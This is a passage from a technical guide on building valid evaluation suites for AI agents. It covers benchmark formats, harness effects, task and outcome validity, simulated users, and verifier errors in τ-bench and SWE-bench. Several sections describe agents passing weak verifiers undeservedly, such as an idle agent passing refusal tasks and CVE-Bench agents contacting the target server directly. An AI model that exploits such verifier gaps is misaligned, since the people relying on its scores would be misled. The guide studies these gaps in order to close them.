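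By default, Harbor averages rewards across tasks and counts a missing reward as 0, which is the safer choice here. But its debugging guide warns against treating a failed run as a low score, and advises contributors to fix infrastructure errors and rerun before interpreting the results. The team can follow both rules by deciding before the run which errors count as infrastructure errors. If the shop's database fails to start, that is the team's fault, so the team reruns the trial. An overfull context counts as a failure because it would also happen in production. When the cause is unclear, the team can report both extremes: 74% if every crashed trial would have failed, and 90% if every one would have passed.

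### Formats for sharing a suite

Packaging the tasks, environment and verifier in a known format lets other people run the refund suite without asking its developers how. It also lets them use the same files for both training and testing. Five current formats differ mainly in what the author has to write and where the scoring happens.

| Format | What the author writes | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
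| Harbor task folders | One folder per task: instruction, settings, container recipe, reference solution, test script | The test script writes a number to a file |
| NeMo Gym | Rows of task data plus a server with tools and session state, or Harbor folders | A `verify()` function on the server, or the folder's tests |
| verifiers library | A Python package with training tasks, test tasks, tools and scoring functions | Weighted sum of the functions |
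| OpenEnv | A containerised web server that answers `reset`, `step` and `state` calls | Inside the environment, returned as a reward |
| CUBE | Python classes for tools, tasks and the benchmark, plus a few debug tasks and a scripted agent | An `evaluate` call |

Harbor stores each task in a folder. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task doesn't depend on the Harbor framework, so any program that can read the folder can run it. This format suits tasks that each need their own software, such as a particular code repository with a bug in it. The refund tasks all use the same shop, so 100 folders would mostly hold copies of it. NVIDIA recommends data rows for such cases. One server would provide the shop, and each customer would have a row.

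Harbor's format has also spread furthest beyond its own project. By November 2026, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym accepted Harbor folders alongside its own format, and another NVIDIA tool runs them for evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* maps each part of the folder to its counterpart in Inspect AI, another evaluation framework. Android Bench, a benchmark of AI models, moved to Harbor in July, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). Hugging Face's training library, TRL, can train models on the same folders, though the integration is still experimental.

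The other projects are active too. In May 2026 the verifiers documentation recommended building reusable environments with a newer interface that separates tasks from harnesses. Hugging Face's OpenEnv catalogue listed 35 featured environments in July, including a wrapper for Terminal-Bench 2. Most of this software is changing quickly, so a results record should also include the framework's version. NVIDIA's evaluation tool, for example, works only with Harbor versions from 0.23 up to but not including 0.25.

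Moving a suite between formats can change its scores, for example because the default time limit is shorter or a sentence is missing from a tool description. Harbor therefore requires a "parity" experiment for ported benchmarks, in which the same agent runs on the original and the port, ideally three times each. The results match if the two ranges of scores overlap. The refund team could use the same test to check that its packaged suite behaves like the original shop. This test is lenient, because extra runs can widen each range but never narrow it, which makes a small but real difference easier to miss with more runs. Harbor recommends a task-by-task comparison when the scores disagree, but it is worth making even when they agree.

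### CUBE, call by call

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface, Common Unified Benchmark Environments, that all of these platforms could support. An author wraps a benchmark once, and any platform that supports the interface can use it for testing, training or generating data. The design combines Gym's loop with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

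In the refund suite, the evaluation harness would first get the list of tasks from the benchmark. It would then call `spawn` with the name of Dana Reyes's task and, optionally, a seed, which returns the address of a running copy of the task. A `reset` call works as in Gym and returns her opening request. The agent lists and uses the available tools through MCP's own calls, which return a tool's output and nothing about the score. When the conversation ends, the harness calls `evaluate`, which returns the reward and two flags, one for whether the task has ended and one for whether a limit cut it short. A `close` call cleans up.

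An agent can also act through a Gym-style `step` call, which carries out an action and evaluates the state. This is convenient for training, but the call returns the reward, so a test harness has to remove it before passing the rest to the model. The harness must also remove the `info` field, where a benchmark's author may put correct answers or the verifier's source code. Lacoste and colleagues include this privileged information to help a language-model judge work out why a trial failed, and to let a better-informed model teach another in training.

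The seed fixes the environment's own random choices. If the shop draws names and amounts at random, the same seed gives the same customer and order every time. The seed doesn't fix what the agent or the simulated customer writes, unless their models are also set up to produce repeatable output.

Every CUBE package must include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent guaranteed to solve them. A test command runs the script and reports an error unless the reward is exactly 1.0. The check doesn't use a language model, so developers can run it after every code change. It covers only a small sample of tasks, whereas Harbor requires a passing solution for every task. If Dana's case were the refund package's only debug task, the check would miss a typo in another task's required state.

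A separate stress test checks that resets are repeatable, that parallel tasks don't affect each other, and that the benchmark stays within its declared resources. For the refund shop, the reset check could issue a refund, reset the task, and compare the database row by row with the original. It could then reset again and confirm that nothing changes. The isolation check could start two copies of Dana's case at once, refund the kettle in one, and confirm that the other still shows no refunds. Isolation faults are hard to spot in ordinary scores because they may appear only when many trials run together, and then they look like mistakes by the agent.

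CUBE was still at an early stage as of June 2026. The AI Alliance, the industry and research group that hosts the project, described the software package in *CUBE Standard* as alpha, with interfaces that might change. Its *cube-harness* page gave the same warning about the program that runs agents on CUBE benchmarks. The group counted ten wrapped benchmarks, and connections to the major platforms were still in development. Lacoste's *Terminal-Bench 2* presented a CUBE version of that benchmark with 89 tasks. The project's registry marked this version as "degraded" and showed that the stress test hadn't run yet. The checks are well designed, but few benchmarks had gone through them.

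### Does the field need a common standard?

The main argument for a shared interface is that it reduces integration work. The AI Alliance counted 307 published agent benchmarks in 2026. If five platforms each need their own connector for each benchmark, developers must write 307 × 5 = 1,535 connectors. With a shared interface, each benchmark needs one wrapper and each platform one connector, for a total of 312. HuggingEnvs, an open collection of environments, shows the duplication on a small scale, implementing each of the same three reference environments in six frameworks. Lacoste and colleagues call this extra work the "integration tax" and argue that it leaves good benchmarks unused and limits which laboratories have the resources to test widely.

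One objection they discuss is that competition will produce a winner without any committee. They reply that platforms are already dividing by purpose, so the likely result is several winners, each with its own catalogue of benchmarks. Events since then give the objection some support, as Harbor's folders now work in software from NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Meridian Labs, and nobody had to agree on a standard first. But CUBE was designed to handle something the folder format doesn't, which is servers that all of a benchmark's tasks share, such as the group of websites in WebArena. In March 2026, Harbor had no way to manage these servers between tasks, and its catalogue didn't include WebArena.

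Another objection is that converters between formats would be enough. Lacoste and colleagues answer that somebody still has to write and maintain the converters, and that each one can introduce errors. This reply may be getting weaker, because coding agents can now write much of the code. HuggingEnvs already offers instructions that let such an agent build an environment in four frameworks from a plain description. But checking that a converted benchmark gives the same scores still takes repeated runs of both the original and the converted version, and a shared interface would avoid some of that work.

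Critics might also prefer a few well-understood benchmarks to hundreds of accessible ones. Lacoste and colleagues reply that developers would fit their agents to a small set, and that the set would drift away from real use. Finally, the design itself is open to doubt, since it could be simpler or could use Gym without MCP. Lacoste and colleagues concede these concerns are valid, and argue only that some standard is better than none.

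The refund team mostly doesn't need to take a side in this argument. It has one suite and one platform, so it would gain little from a universal wrapper today. Keeping the shop, the tasks and the verifier separate from any framework's code is still useful, because it makes it easy to move later, whichever format becomes standard.

### One harness for every model, or the production harness

The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks to a single shared harness while keeping their tasks and success criteria, and scores changed substantially in both directions. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing errors. On τ²-bench's retail cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6%. One ranking reversed on the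 retail cases of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the published results but lost by 28.7% to 55.7% in the shared harness.

Zhu and colleagues compared their own runs with scores the benchmarks had reported, so the harness may not be the only thing that changed. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a property of the model alone. They also show that a shared harness can favor one model over another. GPT-4o was the stronger model in most uses, so a harness in which it loses to GPT-3.5-Turbo by 27 points probably suits it badly. Using a fixed harness removes differences between harnesses from the comparison, but the scores still depend on how well each model works in that particular harness.

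The refund team has to choose between a plain harness, which gives every model the same short prompt and simple loop, and the production harness, which has a long prompt, retries and context management. Suppose the team tests two models in both harnesses and gets these results, with no differences due to chance.

| | Plain harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70% | 83% |
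| New model | 76% | 79% |

Based on the right-hand column, the team should keep the current model if it is choosing an agent to deploy tomorrow. The left-hand column suggests that the new model may be better at refunds in general, and that the production prompt is hurting its performance because the developers tuned it for the current model. A few days of work on the prompt might be worthwhile. With only one column, the team would either deploy the worse agent or dismiss a promising model.

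Changing the harness takes little work if the tasks are separate from it. NVIDIA's *Harbor* page recommends keeping the task and verifier fixed and starting a separate run for each harness configuration. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* shows how to run the same tasks with Claude Code or a custom agent by changing one option. Harbor's Terminus-2 can serve as the plain harness for command-line work, since its only tool for every model is an interactive terminal.

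The production harness sometimes can't be used in training. Harbor distinguishes between external agents, which run outside the container and send commands into it, and installed agents, which run inside it. Hugging Face's integration can train only with external agents, because the training program has to generate each turn itself and record the probabilities of the model's words. An installed agent makes its own model calls and returns a transcript at the end. A team may therefore train its model in a simple harness and deploy it in a complicated one. Training scores then can't show whether the skill carries over, so the test has to include the production harness.

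Running both harnesses also helps locate faults. If the refund agent's score falls in the production harness but not in the plain one, with the same model and tasks, the developers should look at their own prompt and code first. If it falls in both, the more likely causes are the model, the simulated customer or the shop. Running every test twice is expensive, so developers can reasonably use the production harness after every change, and the plain one when a new model comes out or a drop needs explaining.

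## Whether the tasks test the intended ability

Keeping the harness fixed and recording every setting lets the refund team repeat its measurement, but the team may still be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the simulated shop's order records include a field that shows whether a product's seal is broken. In Dana Reyes's case, `get_order` would then show that the headphones are open, and an agent could settle the case correctly without asking her anything. The agent would score 1 for a correct refund, but the developers couldn't tell from that score whether it would ask when it needed to, which is what they wrote the task to test.

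### Two links between ability and score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two properties of a sound test. A task has task validity if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability that the authors want to test. It has outcome validity if the verifier reports success if and only if the agent in fact accomplished the task. A score is evidence of ability only when both links hold:

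ability ⇔ task accomplished ⇔ verifier reports success

The seal field breaks the left-hand link but leaves the other intact, because the refund is correct. The opposite happens if we remove the field and the verifier checks the amount of the refund but not the card. The task is valid again because the agent now has to ask about the headphones, but an agent that sends the 40 dollars to the wrong card still scores 1.

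A task can be invalid because it contains a shortcut, such as the seal field, that lets an agent succeed without the intended ability. It can also be invalid because it is impossible for an agent that has the ability. If Dana's private brief didn't mention the state of the headphones, the simulated customer would have to invent an answer. Whenever she said they were unopened, a careful agent would refund both items and fail. No real task meets the definition perfectly, because agents with the ability sometimes make mistakes and agents without it sometimes guess right. The practical aim is therefore to find the large violations.

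### A checklist built from 17 benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues selected 17 popular agent benchmarks from those that eight large AI developers cited for models released between January 2024 and March 2025 and those that had won awards at academic conferences. They based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, scoring and reporting, on these benchmarks' practices, published reports of flaws in them, and their own experience. They then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws they found.

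The ten checks on tasks fall into three groups. Here they are with an example of each from the refund shop.

| Area | Check | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The prompt gives the versions of the tools | The agent gets current descriptions of all four tools |
| Tools | Outside services stay available, and rate limits don't block the agent | The simulated customer's provider can handle all the conversations |
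| Tools | The harness detects an interruption and stops | A customer who falls silent because of an outage doesn't cost the agent a point |
| Environment | Nothing remains from earlier trials | Each trial starts with a fresh database |
| Environment | The agent has no access to the answers | The required final states are stored elsewhere |
| Environment | The setup is frozen at release | The date in the shop stays at 20 March |
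| Implementation | Somebody has verified the answers | A refund specialist confirms that only the kettle qualifies |
| Implementation | Somebody has verified that each task is solvable | Dana's brief includes the fact that the headphones are open |
| Implementation | An automatic solver can complete the tasks | A script carries out each reference solution |
| Implementation | Somebody has looked into odd results from pilot runs | The developers read the transcripts of easy tasks that every agent fails |

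Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one of these checks, though the failures differ greatly in seriousness. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, is among the seven only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. In WebArena, a replica of Reddit could limit how often an agent made requests, so a capable agent might fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. BIRD, a test of database queries, didn't restore its databases between runs, and a check of 500 of its tasks found that about 12% of the reference queries were wrong. Other failures involved answers that agents could reach and websites that changed after release. The count is good evidence that flaws are common, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the scores are.

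### The agent that did nothing

The best-known flaw is in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The verifier mainly compares the final database with the expected one, which in these tasks is the same as the original. Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran an agent that returned empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

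An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the same airline tasks. It could have passed every task with a forbidden request by leaving the database unchanged, so it must have made changes it shouldn't have in some of them. It also completed some tasks that an idle agent can't, but the total score doesn't show either fact.

Whether this is a fault in the tasks or in the scoring depends on what counts as accomplishing the task. The checklist paper's introduction cites τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but its detailed assessment passes τ-bench on all ten task checks and deducts the points under scoring. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, it is invalid because an agent can do that without knowing any ticket rules. But if the task is to refuse the customer, the fault is in the verifier, which passes an agent that never replied. The refund team's fix works under either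 reading because it requires the agent to tell the customer that it is refusing.

### What has been repaired, and what hasn't

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) re-audited both domains and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. It lists faults such as contradictory booking policies and an instruction to pay with "the credit card" for a customer who has several. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version hosted at Princeton, keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and leaves out those with wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the policy, unclear descriptions, or dates that have already passed. Sierra, the company behind the original, included fixes contributed by users in *𝜏³-Bench*.

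The correct final state of a refusal task is an unchanged database, however carefully someone rewrites the task. Anyone using a repaired version should therefore test it with an agent that does nothing before interpreting other scores.

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) checked each clause of the τ²-bench policies for gaps that would let a competent agent defend more than one action. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, which affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. Cao counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench but objects that the policies stayed the same.

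One gap in the policy is whether passengers with basic-economy tickets may upgrade their cabin in order to change their flights. The policy allows them to upgrade, and it allows passengers in higher cabins to change flights. τ³-bench addressed the gap by editing the simulated customer's instructions in two tasks. The correct answer is now to allow the workaround in one task and to refuse it in the other. Anyone writing a similar task will still have to guess which answer applies.

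Three models passed the seven affected tasks 37% of the time and the other airline tasks 51% of the time. Without the seven, GPT-5's score rises from 60.0% to 64.5%, and its lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking grows from 12.5 points to 16.2. Part of the difference in pass rates comes from how the tasks were selected. Cao confirmed affected tasks only among those that at least one trial had failed, so the seven would tend to have low pass rates anyway. The policy text is still ambiguous, whatever the pass rates. In retail, gaps in the policy didn't matter because modifying an order changes its status, and the software then rejects further changes.

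The refund shop's policy could easily have a similar gap. Suppose an order arrives in two parcels, the kettle on 3 March and the headphones on 10 March, and the customer asks to return the kettle on 5 April. That is 33 days after the first delivery and 26 days after the second, so "within 30 days of delivery" could be read as either ruling out the return or allowing it. The retailer should add a sentence to the policy saying which delivery date counts, which would settle this task and every later one like it. If the retailer doesn't mind which date is used, the verifier should accept both outcomes.

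### Checks on individual tasks

A reference solution can pass the verifier and still be wrong. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) contains 580 customer-service tasks with emotional customers. Its developers replayed the reference solutions, then reviewed every task by hand and found that 101 (17%) needed correction.

Simple scripts can reveal shortcuts. Besides an agent that does nothing, the refund team can run one that refuses every request, one that refunds everything, and one that picks items at random. A two-item order like Dana's has four possible selections (neither item, either one, or both), so the random script is right a quarter of the time. If 40 of the 100 tasks have such orders, it passes about ten of them without reading the policy. The team should compare every real agent with the best of these scripts rather than with a score of zero.

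Two refund specialists can test whether a task has one right answer by working through it separately without seeing the answer key. The developers then look into every disagreement. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-pipeline tasks, shows why this is useful. Its developers asked experts for the correct interpretation of 30 columns of reference data that seemed wrong, but pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time. The developers removed all 30 columns, 1.2% of the benchmark, because they had no reliable answers to replace them.

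A suite also needs both requests the agent should carry out and requests it should refuse, with a separate score for each. The airline tasks include 31 of the first kind and 19 of the second. An agent that correctly refused all 19 but carried out only 6 of the 31 would score 50% overall. So would an agent that correctly refused only 4 but carried out 21. The first would fail most customers with valid requests, while the second would give money away by granting requests it should refuse.

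When every agent fails a task, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. A person can often find out which by trying it with the same tools. For τ-Emotion-Bench, a person completed selected tasks that all the models had failed in every trial. A team that deleted every unsolved task would lose its best measure of future progress. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific visualization, welcomes tasks that no current agent can do, provided human experts can do them.

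Reading the transcripts also helps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives reviewers a procedure for failed τ-bench runs. The reviewer first checks whether the agent broke an explicit rule. If it did, the failure is the agent's. Where the policy is ambiguous, minor deviations count as compliance. The reviewer then checks whether the agent reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If the agent passes both checks, the task is the most likely cause of the failure. The study gave this procedure to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a rubric and compared their verdicts with two manual reviews.

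Tasks that every agent passes deserve the same attention, although developers have less reason to look at them. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit web vulnerabilities, Zhu, Jin and colleagues noticed that agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agent was supposed to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. But the verifier checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. Blocking the direct route cut success rates by 10%.

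### How STAGE-Claw screens generated tasks

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates many of these checks for tasks in which a personal assistant works with real calendars, email, notes and files. An authoring agent turns a short hint into a complete task with a prompt, instructions for building the environment, the expected final state and a verifier. A separate agent checks that all the parts are there, the environment is reproducible, the scoring is objective, and the task contains real difficulties, such as sources that contradict each other.

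The checking agent tests reproducibility by building the environment twice from a clean state and comparing snapshots. It compares digests of the contents of the files and the next 30 days of calendar events, but only the names of reminders, the titles of notes, and the number of relevant emails. In the refund shop, this comparison would catch a setup script that drew new order numbers each time. It would miss a script that set Dana's delivery date to "17 days ago", because two builds on the same day would match. It would also miss a note whose text changed between builds if its title stayed the same.

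The checking agent's verdicts add up to a score out of 100. Tasks above 80 pass, and the others go back to the authoring agent with a diagnosis. Repair takes an average of 2.67 rounds. Human annotators then reviewed 46 tasks and kept 40. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 to build, much less than a commissioned task usually costs.

The annotators rejected 13% of the tasks that reached them, so human review is still needed after automated screening. A combined score also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, even though a single wrong answer can make a task worthless. The checking agent doesn't try to solve the tasks, so its approval doesn't prove that they are solvable. Later results suggest that most of them are, since the best of 11 models scored above 60 out of 100 on 80% of the tasks in its first run.

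### Matching the tasks to real requests

A suite could pass all these checks and still have little to do with what the retailer's customers ask for. Benchmark designers usually write a scenario in ordinary language and then work out the tool calls it requires. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks built this way cover only a narrow subset of the ways agents use tools, and they instead start with the tool calls and then write the scenario.

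The refund team can instead start from its own logs. It draws a few hundred past conversations at random and sorts them by type of request. To turn a conversation into a task, the developers remove personal details, rebuild the order as it stood when the conversation began, and write the customer's brief from what the customer revealed in the conversation. A refund specialist then decides the correct outcome from the policy, because copying what the employee did would also copy the employee's mistakes.

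The logs also show how common each type of request is. The suite has ten tasks of each type, so its plain average gives them equal weight. To estimate the success rate among real customers, the team can use

Σ wₖ pₖ

where wₖ is the share of real requests that are of type k and pₖ is the agent's pass rate on that type. Suppose that late returns make up 60% of requests and the agent passes 95% of them. Partial refunds make up 5%, with a pass rate of 50%, and the other eight types make up 35%, with a pass rate of 80%. The weighted score is 87.5%, while the plain average is 78.5%.

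A random sample will probably miss rare cases that are expensive to get wrong. Suppose one request in 500 is an attempt at fraud, and a mistake on it costs the retailer $1,000 instead of the usual $20. The chance that 100 randomly drawn conversations include no fraud is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The developers therefore need to write these cases themselves and report the results separately.

The separate result can change which agent the retailer should prefer. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 5% of ordinary cases and 10% of fraud cases, and a second makes mistakes in 4% of ordinary cases and 50% of fraud cases. The second has the higher overall success rate, about 96% against 95%, but over 1,000 requests its mistakes cost about $1,800, compared with $1,200 for the first.

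### Simulated and human customers

Even a task taken from a real conversation changes when a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, and also ran the tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

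The simulated customers were easier to help than people were. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. A simulated customer often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person typically gave a name and waited for questions.

In Dana's case, the task is invalid if the simulated customer starts with "I'd like to return a kettle and some headphones I've opened", because the agent then passes without having to ask whether the headphones have been opened. Her brief tells her to admit this only if asked, but she may not follow it. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), simulated customers broke their instructions in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench runs, though the most common violation had almost no effect on the agent's score. The refund team could search each transcript for the customer's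 admission and check that the agent asked first. It could also set a rule in advance to rerun any trial in which she volunteered the fact.

Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly English-speaking people in the United States who were role-playing with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may differ from them too. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) supports the result. It also compares simulated and human users on τ-bench, and concludes that the simulated ones are unreliable proxies.

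Making simulated customers more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The agent was less successful with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than with people, apparently because the models followed the role-playing instructions poorly.

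An inflated score may be harmless when the goal is to compare two versions of an agent. If simulated customers add ten points to both versions' scores, the difference between the scores is still right. The comparison fails when the versions differ in how they handle something that simulated customers rarely do. For example, a prompt that helps the agent deal with curt or angry people might greatly improve its work with real customers without raising its test score.

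Performance also depends on whether the agent communicates by text or voice. *τ-Voice* tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% in text, while voice agents completed 31–51% in clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. If the retailer plans to put its refund agent on the telephone, it can learn little from its text suite about how well the agent will perform there.

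### Simulated tools and data

Some developers also use a language model in place of the environment's software. The model reads the agent's tool call and writes the reply a database would have returned, so nobody has to build the database. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in this role on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. Each model received the environment's current state, the tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and any changes to the state.

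The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99–100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when something had to change. No model exceeded 4% on calls that required five changes. When the predicted state was wrong on calls that required at least three changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of cases.

A model that simulates the refund shop might therefore answer "Refund issued" but fail to reduce the amount still refundable on the order. The shop could then issue a second refund for the same kettle. The agent couldn't tell that anything was wrong, and the verifier would score the trial on a corrupted database.

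These figures partly reflect strict scoring, which required the predicted state to match exactly, including values such as timestamps that the real program generates only when it runs. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Still, the refund team has little reason to risk using a language model for this, since an ordinary database program applies each change exactly. Using a language model to simulate the customer is easier to defend, because many different wordings of her answer would be acceptable.

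Replacing real applications with text can also make a task easier. Liang and colleagues created a version of STAGE-Claw in which the assistant described its changes to calendars and notes instead of making them. Scores rose by 6.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4.8 for Qwen3.5-Plus. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covered only two models and 40 tasks, and much of the increase came from runs that had failed outright with the real applications. Still, describing changes is plausibly easier than making them. In one run on the original version, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing but saved the appointments to a file instead of adding them to the calendar.

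Invented data can hide problems in the same way. The simulated shop has one account per customer and a delivery date for every order. If the real database has duplicate accounts and missing dates, the simulated one should too.

### Whether a score predicts live results

To show that the suite predicts results in deployment, the retailer would need to compare suite scores with live results for several versions of the agent. It would record the ranking predicted by the suite scores, then randomly assign real customers to the versions. Refund specialists would judge a sample of each version's conversations against the policy, without knowing which version produced them. Two versions would be too few, because a random ranking would be right half the time. With five, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being exactly right.

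Customer satisfaction is easier to collect than specialists' judgments, but it measures something else. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark, and some from participants who were happy to get what the policy didn't allow.

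The experiment is also difficult in practice because the retailer won't want to give customers a version that did badly in the suite. It will mostly compare versions with similar scores. Chance can easily change how those versions rank with customers, so a useful suite might seem to predict nothing.

Each study described here covers only part of this chain. Zhou and colleagues come closest because they used human customers, but their main comparison has one agent and no live service. That comparison shows that a suite's score can be too high, but not whether the suite ranks agents correctly. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The VentureBeat survey of failures after release covered live use but didn't match test scores with success rates.

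The refund team can start with a smaller check of its own. Specialists judge 200 randomly chosen live conversations and find that the agent settled 75% of them correctly, compared with a weighted suite score of 87%. The standard error of the live figure is about 3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The team can then compare the two results for each type of request. If they match for late returns but not for partial refunds, the developers should start by reading the live conversations about partial refunds and looking for anything their simulated customers never do.

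## Whether a passing score means the task was done

The suite's score can also differ from live results because of poor outcome validity, meaning the verifier accepts wrong refunds or rejects correct ones. Rewriting the tasks won't fix these verifier errors.

### Two error rates behind one score

Let p be the share of trials in which the agent really accomplishes the task. Let t be the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and f the share of incorrect work that it accepts. The measured pass rate is then

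q = tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the refund team compares two agents, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct work from both. The first agent settles 60% of cases correctly, and the verifier accepts 20% of its failures, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62%. The second agent settles 50% correctly, but the verifier accepts half of its failures, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Going by these scores, the team would deploy the second agent even though it settles fewer cases correctly.

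The ranking reverses because f differs between the agents. If t and f were the same for both, the gap between their scores would be (t − f) times the true gap. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true lead of ten points would shrink to seven, which is still in the right direction but harder to tell from luck. But f depends on which mistakes an agent makes. A verifier that doesn't check the card inflates the score of an agent that often picks the wrong one, but not the score of an agent that always picks the right one.

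The value of t can also differ between agents. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR in which agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it did better.

Each kind of verifier makes characteristic mistakes in both directions.

| Verifier | Incorrect work it may accept | Correct work it may reject |
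|---|---|---|
| Answer matching: looks for "40 dollars" in the agent's reply | "I can't refund the 40 dollars" | "I've refunded forty dollars" |
| Software tests: run code that an agent wrote for the shop | Code that fails on cases the tests leave out | Code that names a function differently from the tests |
| State comparison: checks the database after the trial | A correct refund plus a change in a table nobody checks | A valid outcome that the task's author didn't foresee |
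| Model judge: reads the transcript against a rubric | A polite, confident reply that misstates the policy | A correct refusal in an unusual style |

### Matching an answer

The simplest verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Strict matching rejects correct answers that are written differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Some tasks were also ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

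Several things changed at once, so the 53-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the grading errors alone. The case also illustrates that people tend to find the errors that lower scores, because a company has much more reason to investigate a low score for its own model than a high one.

A looser verifier accepts any reply that contains the right text, so an agent can pass by giving the right answer along with several wrong ones. The checklist study by Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in WebArena, the benchmark of realistic websites. WebArena's model judge also accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Together, these problems inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Developers can reduce them by stating the required format in the task, accepting equivalent forms, and rejecting replies that contain extra answers.

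### Testing code

Coding benchmarks usually run the agent's code against tests. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. It must write a change that makes a set of failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. The agent doesn't see the tests. The programmers who fixed the bug wrote them to check their own fix, so another correct fix may not pass them.

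In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had screened for fairness. A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

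In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't cover. The fix behind one problem had resolved three separate bugs, but the agent received a description of only one and had to pass tests for all three.

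Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84% unless it guessed or remembered what the faulty tests required. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the engineers looked only at problems that were difficult for o3. That selection also makes the audit much better at finding correct work that the tests reject than incorrect work that they accept.

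OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter, this time run on all 731 public tasks, flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

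OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models still pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be undeserved. The engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-assisted review reported this fault in only 4.1%.

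Tests that check too little can inflate scores. In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small, fast programs for graphics chips, and the benchmark compares their output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The tests varied the numbers in those inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier study and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

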